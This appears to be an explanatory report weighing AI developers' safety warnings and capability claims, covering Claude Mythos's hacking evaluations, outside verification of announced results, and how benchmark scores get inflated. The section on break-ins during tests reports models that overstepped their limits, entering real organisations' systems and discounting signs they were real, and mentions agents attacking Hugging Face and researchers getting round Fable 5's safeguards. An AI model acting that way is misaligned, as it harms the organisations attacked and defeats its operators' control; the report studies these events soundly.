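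Suppose a company believes that there is a 10% chance of extinction if every developer races, and that the chance would fall only to 9% if it dropped out, because others would take its place. With eight billion people alive, that one-point reduction would prevent 80 million expected deaths. Anyone who believed these numbers and cared about other people would have a very strong reason to stop, even if it meant giving up a trillion-dollar business. The excuse that others would take its place works only if the company thinks that its departure would not lower the risk, for example because it is more careful than its rivals and improves the whole industry.

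Amodei thinks Anthropic makes AI development safer by taking part in it. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices to compete for staff and customers, and he says he would stop if he came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But every laboratory can believe that it is the careful one, and that belief is very profitable. Coxon said there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which can help to justify pushing ahead. Sincere people who have persuaded themselves that their company is the careful one are therefore about as likely to keep racing as cynics are. Continued racing is strong evidence only against the possibility that developers are sincere and also think their own company makes things worse.

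Critics also point to the timing of Anthropic's warnings. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus. Three days later it became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI. Amodei's essays followed in June and September, and the shares began trading on 19 November. But the company spent nearly six months of 2026 preparing to go public, and it had also issued warnings in the months before that. With so many warnings, some were bound to fall close to an important date. A better sign of marketing would be warnings that grew more frequent or stronger as the sale approached, then declined afterwards. The warnings had not stopped by November, when Amodei published the second part of his essay.

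Once a company has outside shareholders, its leaders can blame shareholder pressure when they race. Mills expects pressure from public investors to make it harder for Anthropic to put safety first. But Mowshowitz reports that a special class of share will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely, so they have less of an excuse than most leaders, and any compromise on safety will be mostly their choice.

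### Whose belief, and what it is worth

People within a company disagree, so "OpenAI believes" can be a misleading phrase. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved the problem of controlling AI well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Meanwhile, OpenAI's lobbyists were opposing audits in the states, and its product staff had just presented a new model as a leap towards human-level AI. These people have different jobs, and none of them was necessarily lying. What the company does depends on who wins the argument inside it.

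For this reason, evidence about one person shouldn't be applied to a whole company. Coxon's lost shares support Coxon's own claims, and Hubinger's admission that there is no plan supports Hubinger's. Samuel Marks made it clear that he was speaking for himself. The best evidence of a company's priorities is what its leaders approve when safety and money conflict. Anthropic's record is mixed. It fought the Pentagon, but it also weakened its promises and kept racing.

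Sincere warnings can still be wrong. Amodei was worried about AI in 2016, when AI systems could do very little, so he might well be worried now even if today's models were harmless. His long history of worry is evidence that he is sincere, but it also makes his fear, by itself, weak evidence about Claude.

A change of mind is more useful, because something must have caused it. Geoffrey Hinton had thought that human-level AI was decades away, and shortened his estimate in 2023. That year, Amodei thought that pausing AI made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. In September 2026 he wrote that he had become convinced of the need to slow down. He named the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as one of the causes, and cited an investigation of it by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Outsiders can examine what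 the agents did, even though they can't inspect Amodei's state of mind.

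## Four announcements checked by outsiders

Between 2019 and 2026, outsiders checked three announcements by OpenAI and one by Anthropic about their models. How well they could check each one depended on what the company let them see.

### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. OpenAI published a small version and withheld the full one, which was about twelve times as large. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam.

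At first outsiders had little more than samples to go on. OpenAI was fairly open about them. It noted that the best-known one, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, had taken ten tries, and said that the model wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects. It also called its decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong.

OpenAI released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model on 5 November. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had trained and published their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The claim about quality held up reasonably well. Researchers at Cornell found that readers rated the full model's articles 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.07 for a medium-sized version that OpenAI had released in May. The claim about danger had less support, since OpenAI itself reported seeing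 "no strong evidence of misuse" so far.

Sceptics still bring up the GPT-2 announcement. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, points out that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, now at Anthropic, co-wrote it, and accuses them of repeating "scare, hype, release" for seven years. OpenAI had no product to sell in February 2019, but it set up a for-profit arm the following month and took $1 billion from Microsoft in July, so it stood to gain from publicity.

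A cautious company would also hold a model back, watch what happened and then release it, so the sequence alone can't distinguish caution from showmanship. But GPT-2 does show that OpenAI once overestimated how much harm a particular model would do in its first months, which is a reason to discount its next warning somewhat.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that lists them and records which are still open. On 17 October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

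Bloom could check this at once and called it "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. On Bloom's website, "open" meant only that he didn't personally know of a paper that solved the problem. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found such papers.

The search was useful, because a solution can sit for decades in an obscure journal under a title that doesn't mention Erdős. But "found solutions" can mean either finding an existing proof or inventing a new one, which are very different achievements. Weil may well have misunderstood his colleagues, since it would have been foolish to lie knowingly about a public list whose owner was certain to read the claim. The claim collapsed within days because it was specific and an independent expert already understood the subject better than he did.

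### A proof that anyone can check

Eleven months later OpenAI announced a much larger mathematical result, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning reach infinite speed in a finite time, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for the answer. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that a smooth flow can blow up if a smooth outside force acts on it, which counts as a solution under the official statement of the problem. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

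OpenAI's proof is written in a formal language, in which each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. Anyone can run a program that checks every step. People still have to read the theorem's statement to make sure it matches the original problem, but the statement is far shorter than the proof.

A correct checker almost never accepts a false theorem, so its acceptance is very strong evidence that the theorem is true, whatever OpenAI's motives. Someone who stopped believing OpenAI after the Erdős episode can accept the theorem without changing their opinion of the company.

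The checker's result doesn't show who deserves the credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. Both sides have something to gain, since Buckmaster wants recognition and Alpöge's employer competes with OpenAI. To settle the matter, outsiders would need OpenAI's records of what its agents read and when.

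Outsiders would need the same records to confirm the 10,000 agents and the 88 hours, the parts of the announcement that most advertise OpenAI's product. The mathematics could be checked without those records. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a flow can blow up with no outside force. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, wrote that month that this proof also has a computer-checkable version.

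### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

A software flaw is nearly as easy to check as a proof, because a programmer can look at the faulty code and see whether it fails. But publishing a flaw before the software's makers have fixed it also tells criminals about it. In April 2026 Anthropic therefore had a good reason to keep most of its evidence secret, though it could have given the same reason if the evidence had been poor.

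Anthropic accidentally leaked the existence of the model, Claude Mythos Preview, two weeks before announcing it, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. On 7 April, Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), claimed that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws.

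Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It offered the model to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, so they could fix their products before other developers caught up. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source software (code anyone can read and reuse). The credits are for Anthropic's own model, so they cost the company less than giving the same amount in cash.

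Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), a team at Anthropic, presented the technical evidence in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They described a few repaired flaws in detail, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They could not describe the rest because more than 99% were still unrepaired, and they admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

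Carlini and colleagues found a partial way around the problem. For several secret flaws they published a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the hash, and it is practically impossible to write a different document with the same hash. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of telling the software's makers about the flaw, so that readers could compute the hash themselves and confirm that the company had the document in April. If the company was bluffing, it would be exposed by that deadline. The hashes can't show that a flaw is serious, though, or that thousands of others exist.

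Willison, the programmer and blogger, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction sounded necessary to him. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues instead that readers should treat release documents as advertising aimed at customers and investors, though it adds that this doesn't make everything in them false.

### The objections

In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus complained that the model had faced an easier task than a real attacker would. The best-publicised comparison used Firefox, where Mythos produced 181 working attacks and Anthropic's previous model only two. Some of the browser's normal protections were off, and Firefox's makers had already repaired the flaws. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that Mythos could break into an up-to-date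 browser. But it is decent evidence that Mythos was much more skilled than the older model, which had the same advantages and failed almost every time.

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport objects that none of this was new, citing a 2024 study in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known flaws that researchers gave it. Anthropic had already reported that its previous model had found more than 500 unknown ones. Mythos scored 83.1% on a standard security benchmark and its predecessor 66.6%, which Newport considers solid progress but no nightmarish leap. Anthropic later raised the older model's score to 74%, which narrows the gap further. But about 5% of the benchmark's tasks are too vaguely worded to solve reliably, so scores were already close to the highest achievable and the benchmark couldn't show a large improvement.

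Newport's most striking evidence was that cheap, freely downloadable models could apparently find the same flaws. He cites the chief executive of Hugging Face, the AI security expert Stanislav Fort and the security writer Bruce Schneier. One of Newport's readers pointed out that the chief executive was quoting an experiment Fort had run at AISLE, a security company. Schneier's view also rested on AISLE's work. All three were therefore relying on one experiment, run by a company that sells its own AI system for finding flaws.

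AISLE acknowledged that it had shown the small models the faulty piece of code directly, often with a hint about what to look for, whereas Mythos had started from whole programs. It argued that a cheap model can make up for this limit by checking all of the code.

Whether that works depends on false alarms. Suppose a program has 10,000 pieces of code, ten of which contain a flaw. A cheap model that spots nine of the ten flaws but also flags 10% of the sound pieces will produce about 1,008 reports, and somebody has to read them all to find the nine real ones. A model that finds the same nine flaws but wrongly flags only 1% of the sound pieces will produce about 109 reports, which makes it far more useful.

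Schneier's main criticism in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay written with David Lie, is that Anthropic had shown "a highlight reel of spectacular successes" without saying how often Mythos wrongly called code vulnerable. Schneier and Lie note that other researchers had found models that catch nearly every real bug but also report nonexistent bugs in code that has already been fixed. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a much angrier post on a security blog, adds that the model's 244-page system card gives neither a count of the flaws nor a false-alarm rate.

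The experts who made these complaints still took the danger seriously. Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026). But in the same post he accepted that the new models write effective attacks without human help, and that people who were panicking were right about the problem, if not necessarily about its timing. He also suggested that OpenAI had announced its own restricted model out of envy of the attention Anthropic was getting. Envy may explain how OpenAI publicised the model, but Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on the day of Anthropic's announcement that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model for limited release.

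In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus also credited Anthropic with restraint. He thought the model was probably less alarming than the company made it sound, but he wanted governments to decide what companies may release, because outsiders can't tell real concern from marketing.

### How many of the alarms were real

Anthropic supplied part of the missing information on 22 May, in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). It reported that Mythos had found 6,202 flaws in open-source software that the model rated as high or critical in severity. People had checked 1,752 of these, with six independent security firms doing nearly all the checking and Anthropic the rest. They found that 90.6% were real, and that 62.4% were real and at or near the severity Mythos had given them.

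This is good for a program that reads other people's code unaided, but less impressive than the result announced in April, when Carlini and colleagues reported that expert reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. In the larger May sample, only about 69% of the flaws that turned out to be real kept their high or critical rating. The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, but the early sample seems to have made the model look better than it was.

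The figures don't fully answer Schneier and Lie's question about the model's unfiltered output. In April, Carlini and colleagues used a second copy of Mythos to discard false or trivial reports before any person saw them. If Anthropic did the same in May, the 90.6% describes only the reports that passed the filter.

The update's repair figures attracted more suspicion. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had repaired 75. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found this "weird", thought something was fishy about the data, and said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. One of his readers objected that he couldn't know this either without the data he was accusing Anthropic of withholding.

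Anthropic's explanation for the slow repairs is believable. The usual 90-day repair period had not run out, many of the maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up. But the public can't examine a flaw until it is repaired, so the slow repairs left outsiders waiting for the evidence.

### What the British testers found

Meanwhile, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had evaluated Mythos with tests it chose itself. AISI has measured the hacking skills of AI models since 2023.

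Some of the tests are puzzles in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

A harder test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed a separate simulation of an industrial site.

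AISI's simulated networks had nobody defending them, and a model was not penalized for doing things that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once inside, but said it did not know whether the model could attack well-defended ones. This claim is narrower than the ones that alarmed the press. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had told his audience in April that Mythos could break into "almost any computer on Earth". In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he withdrew that claim and gave a 50% chance that people had overstated the model's abilities.

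Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to rank models precisely. A model that succeeds 45% of the time would get three or fewer successes in ten attempts about 27% of the time, and six or more about 26% of the time. So the difference between 3 and 6 successes could easily be luck, both between two versions of Mythos and between Mythos and GPT-5.5. The industrial simulation makes a real improvement more likely. Even these few successes show that models could now sometimes carry out an attack of this length from start to finish.

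### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The most thorough outside review came from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Its review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026), separates discovering a flaw from turning it into a working attack, two skills that Anthropic's announcement had put together.

For the second skill, Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into an index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was a major advance in writing attacks.

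It could also explain why sensible people had thought the two models were equal. Some early tests used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos that was about as good as GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. On AISI's six longest puzzles, for example, Mythos succeeded every time, and GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six even with a tight limit on how much text it could process.

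Epoch AI's index is not entirely independent of Anthropic. Epoch AI says much of the jump came from four sets of tests. AISI built one, but Anthropic built another and supported the development of the other two. Anthropic disclosed that support, and supporting a test doesn't mean rigging it, but a developer that helps create tests of a skill may favour the kinds of task it knows its model does well.

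The evidence on discovery was less clear. The number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations disclosed was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given out a large sum in free credits, and people who spend much more on searching will find more flaws, even with an old model.

By Wiblin's rough estimate, Mozilla fixed about 25 security flaws a month in Firefox in 2025. The monthly figure rose to about 65 in February and March, when Mozilla was using Anthropic's previous model with better software around it, and to 423 in April. Work with Mythos accounted for 271 of the April fixes. The surrounding software and the new model therefore both contributed to the increase, though spending also changed.

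Carlini and colleagues had run something closer to a fair comparison, giving each model one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 starting points in open-source programs. They graded how badly each program crashed on a five-point scale. Mythos caused 595 crashes in the two mildest grades, about twice as many as its predecessor. It also reached the worst grade, complete control of the program, ten times, and its predecessor never did. These are Anthropic's own numbers, but they fit Epoch AI's conclusion that the advance was larger in exploiting flaws than in finding them.

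The hardest test of Mythos's ability to find flaws was curl, a widely used data-transfer tool whose code people had already searched with several AI systems. Mythos reported five flaws, but only one was real, and it was minor. The project's lead maintainer said he saw no evidence that Mythos found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools had.

The same model could produce both that result and Anthropic's 90.6%. Most alarms will be real in code with many flaws left, but even a careful model's few alarms will be mostly false in code that others have already cleaned. Five reports are also too few to calculate a rate from, and curl's maintainers remarked that there weren't many false alarms. Epoch AI thinks fewer false alarms may be Mythos's main practical advantage in finding flaws, because checking reports takes so much human time.

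Marcus and Newport were right in April that earlier models could already find many flaws and that the demonstrations were easier than real attacks, but they were wrong to treat the new model as a minor improvement. Newport had concluded that people should almost entirely discount the companies' claims until someone independent verifies them. In this case, a reader who followed his rule would have missed the advance for only a short time, while one who took the press coverage literally would have believed something that Wiblin later had to take back.

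### From "too dangerous" to on sale

On 9 June Anthropic launched a model of the same class in two forms. Claude Fable 5, the public one, passes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with some of these safeguards removed, and only approved organisations could use it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) observed that Anthropic had said less than three months earlier that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

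Marcus took this as proof that the media had fallen for a trick. He wrote that the danger had vanished just as companies were starting to limit their AI spending, and after Anthropic's valuation had risen sharply.

Anthropic could reply that it had always said it hoped to release such models once it had better safeguards, and that the dangerous version was still restricted. At the launch, it said that its safeguards were now "robust enough" and that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a general way around them without finding one. It also disclosed that AISI had made progress towards one in a short initial test. The safeguards blocked some harmless work by paying customers, which a company would have wanted to avoid if it thought the danger was imaginary.

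The dates are harder to defend. On 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which the company and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop". Seven days later Anthropic had those safeguards. Nobody develops and tests such safeguards in a week, so either the statement was out of date when Anthropic published it or the company's standard had dropped. Both possibilities are reasons to be sceptical of Anthropic's statements about its own safeguards, though neither is evidence about how well Mythos can hack.

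Restricting the model also had commercial advantages. It gave some of the world's largest companies access to Anthropic's best product, and once their credits ran out they would pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. It may also have helped with a shortage of computing power. Even in June, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks, unless it had the capacity to continue.

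Anthropic was soon arguing that its model was less dangerous than others thought. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had got round some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the order covered all foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspended the models for everybody because it couldn't check its users' nationality.

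Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the government lifted the controls on 30 June, says that several weaker models could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found for the Amazon researchers. AISLE had made much the same argument about Mythos in April. The argument may be correct in both cases, since the Amazon researchers had not drawn out the model's most advanced abilities. But Anthropic stressed how powerful its model was when that justified a restricted launch, and how ordinary its output was when that would get the product back on sale.

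Some complaints about Fable 5 concerned AI research rather than hacking. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic had made the model perform worse on some AI research without telling users. After an outcry, Anthropic agreed to notify users whenever it limited a reply. An outsider who had tested the model on such research before then could have mistaken a deliberate limit for a lack of ability.

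Anthropic kept restricting the more powerful version. On 6 October it replaced its arrangements for security professionals with three tiers of access that they have to apply for. This is consistent with the company believing its warning about hacking, although such a programme also brings in customers.

### Break-ins during tests

From July to September 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations during security tests. Anthropic described four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had left the models connected to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had done something similar, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

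One reading is that these incidents support the warnings. Anthropic judged that its models had behaved badly by discounting signs that the systems were real and recklessly continuing their task, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Anyone worried about losing control of AI will find it alarming that a model can do this much damage while trying to obey.

On the other reading, people are to blame. Somebody instructed a model to hack, told it that nothing was real and then connected it to the internet by mistake. When the model attacked the systems it could reach, it did roughly what its operators had asked. Describing this as a machine breaking loose makes a careless test sound like an early sign of superintelligence. The two readings agree on the events but differ on whether the model should have known better.

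The incidents are better evidence than most announcements about hacking because someone other than the developer observed them. A company whose systems a model has entered has its own records, and little reason to help the model's developer advertise. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July, even competes with OpenAI. The break-ins also answer part of the question AISI left open in April, since the targets were real. They don't show how models would do against a well-defended target, because readers can learn little about the defences from a successful attack unless the victim reveals how good they were.

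## Benchmark scores reported by the developers

Outsiders rarely examine an announcement as closely as they examined the one about Mythos. For most new models, the main evidence is a table in which the developer compares its model's benchmark scores with those of rivals. Anyone could in principle give the same questions to the same models, so a score seems more objective than a warning. But the score also depends on the test's setup, which the developer usually chooses.

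### How a developer arrives at a score

A developer chooses the tests, the version of the model, the prompt, the tools the model may use, how long it may work, how many tries it gets and how to mark the answers. Each choice can raise the score without the developer saying anything false.

The choice of tests can greatly affect how a model compares with its rivals. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, its model was about as good as American models two months old. On CAISI's tests, some of which are not public, it performed like an American model eight months old. According to Live in the Future's *DeepSeek Says It's 2 Months Behind GPT-5. NIST Says 8*, the model was 2 points behind the best American one on a public programming benchmark and 18 points behind on a programming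 test that CAISI built itself. American officials have an interest in finding that America is ahead, but CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results.

The wording of the prompt usually has a smaller effect. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* points out that OpenAI had GPT-4o reason step by step, but not the rival models in its comparison chart. Tested the same way as the rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. OpenAI disclosed the difference in a caption.

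A developer can also benefit unintentionally from a lucky prompt. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested many plausible prompts on embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search it. Most published scores were above the median of the scores obtained in the study. A developer may simply have reported the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

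The number of tries can make a much bigger difference. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each problem in a set. It will score about 60% if it answers each problem once, about 68% if it answers five times and at least three answers must be right, and about 99% if one right answer out of five is enough.

Models also do better when they can work for longer. In November 2025, Epoch AI, which runs its own tests, let models use ten times as much text on each problem in one mathematics benchmark because they kept reaching the limit. An independent tester who limits computing too tightly can therefore underestimate a model, so the lower of two scores may be the misleading one.

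Benchmark scores also depend on how answers are marked. Stanford HAI describes a benchmark whose software accepted "$5" as correct but rejected "5 dollars". *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a study of cybersecurity tests, gives more serious examples. In one test, models must identify the group behind a hacking campaign. Llama 3.3 named the right group in 22 of 50 questions, or 44%, but the benchmark's software can also give credit for related groups, which raises the score to 70%. On another test, Google's Gemma 4 scored 100% because the software could read only two of its answers and ignored the rest. Counting the unreadable answers as wrong would give 0.2%. With a standardised set-up, the model scored 70.9%.

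Finally, the developer has to find scores for its rivals. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviews 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 22 of the reports, the developers copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other documents. Only eight reports include any test by a third party. Copying gives the developer another choice, because published scores for the same model differ. *Rufus-Air* (2026) lists scores of 92.92, 90.36 and 89.48 for one version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on the same mathematics test. A developer whose model scored 91 could win or lose the comparison depending on which score it copied.

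### The table that kept changing

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, withdrew the announcement and republished it that afternoon with different numbers. It said the withdrawal was unrelated to the scores. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. Astra's reported hallucination rate had fallen from 4.2% to 2%, and its predecessor's from 12.2% to 9.4%, but OpenAI later restored the original figures. The reported score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%.

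Some changes helped Anthropic by raising its models' scores on a health benchmark. OpenAI said that most scores vary by a few points with the model version, the scaffold and the run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common, but he wants companies to report what they changed.

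The swing in Fable's mathematics score was also less dramatic than it looks. The hardest part of FrontierMath has only 41 private problems, and the three scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. If a model has a probability *p* of solving each of *n* problems, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 88% on 41 problems, that is about 5 points, so a difference of two or four problems is weak evidence of a real change.

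Astra's most famous score came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the benchmark, confirmed that Astra scored 99.9% with a particularly powerful scaffold. With the standard scaffold it scored 62.7%. Many reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had used the standard scaffold. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this comparison too. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

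OpenAI warned that "evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", so customers who use the model at a lower effort setting should expect weaker results.

### Publishing the best of twenty

Chatbot Arena ranks models by votes. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players from their game results. A model with a 20-point lead over another would win about 53% of the votes between them.

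*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some developers privately tested many versions of a model on the ranking site Chatbot Arena and published only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor of these developers, but they also ran an experiment that shows why private testing matters. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. Four other models ranked between the two copies.

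Suppose a developer submits 20 variants that are all equally good, with a true rating of μ. Each measured rating is μ plus a random error with standard deviation σ. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest rating will on average be

μ + 1.87σ.

If the 21-point margin of error is the usual 95% margin, σ is about 11. The developer can therefore expect to gain about 20 points by publishing only its best result, even though its variants are all equally good. Four times as many votes would halve the error.

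| Equally good variants tested | Expected gain, margin of error ±21 | Expected gain with four times the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 16 | 8 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 24 | 12 |

Arena, the organisation that runs the site, estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the figure in the last column, and said the gain disappears as new users vote on the published model. The researchers' simulations produced larger gains, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, with about 50 points for 20 variants in one place and about 100 points for ten in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply, mainly objects that these results depend on how much variation the researchers assumed.

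Arena also objected that real variants differ in quality, and that a good benchmark should help a developer find its best one. That is reasonable, but "best" here means best at winning Arena votes. The Decoder reports that Meta admitted to submitting a version of Llama 4 optimised for the site, and that the ordinary version, which people could download, did much worse.

Arena denied that it had favoured the large companies, saying that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. This removes most of the luck from the rating, but readers still don't learn how the rejected variants did.

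### FrontierMath and o3

Epoch AI created FrontierMath from new problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve, and keeps nearly all of them private so that models can't learn the answers in training. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved over 25% of the problems, while every model then on sale solved less than 2%. BusinessGhana reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said this score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that o3 used a lot of computing on each problem. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI found that the released model solved about 10%.

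Epoch AI suggests in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that OpenAI may have used a better scaffold or more computing power, or that the difference in scores may have come from the problems, since OpenAI used a set of 180 and Epoch AI a later set of 290. The released model also differed from the one demonstrated. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the earlier version, said all the released versions used less computing power.

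OpenAI's December announcement had also included a lower score, similar to Epoch AI's, but most people remembered the 25%. Elliot Glazer, of Epoch AI, was "pretty sure" the public couldn't get the higher performance. The smaller o3-mini had a similar gap. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI reported that it solved over 32% of the problems, while Epoch AI measured 11%.

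Many people were more troubled by who had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them and had access to the solutions to all but 50, a set Epoch AI was still preparing. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the funding, and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about it. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had promised, but only verbally, not to train models on the problems.

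There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this promise. If o3 had memorised the answers, it should have done well in Epoch AI's test too, although the change of version weakens that argument. The arrangement still gave OpenAI an advantage over its competitors, and for a while readers couldn't take it into account because they didn't know about it.

The benchmark also contained many mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores then rose across the board, while the ranking of models changed little. The old scores had therefore underestimated the models' abilities.

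### Tests whose answers are on the internet

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects. The model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, which must then pass automatic tests that the model can't see. OpenAI created this version in 2024, after experts removed faulty tasks from an older one, and developers soon began to quote their scores on it in announcements.

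OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended that developers stop using the benchmark. The company's engineers had examined 138 tasks that o3 often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests, for example, required a function name that the task description never mentioned. About 82 tasks were therefore faulty, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

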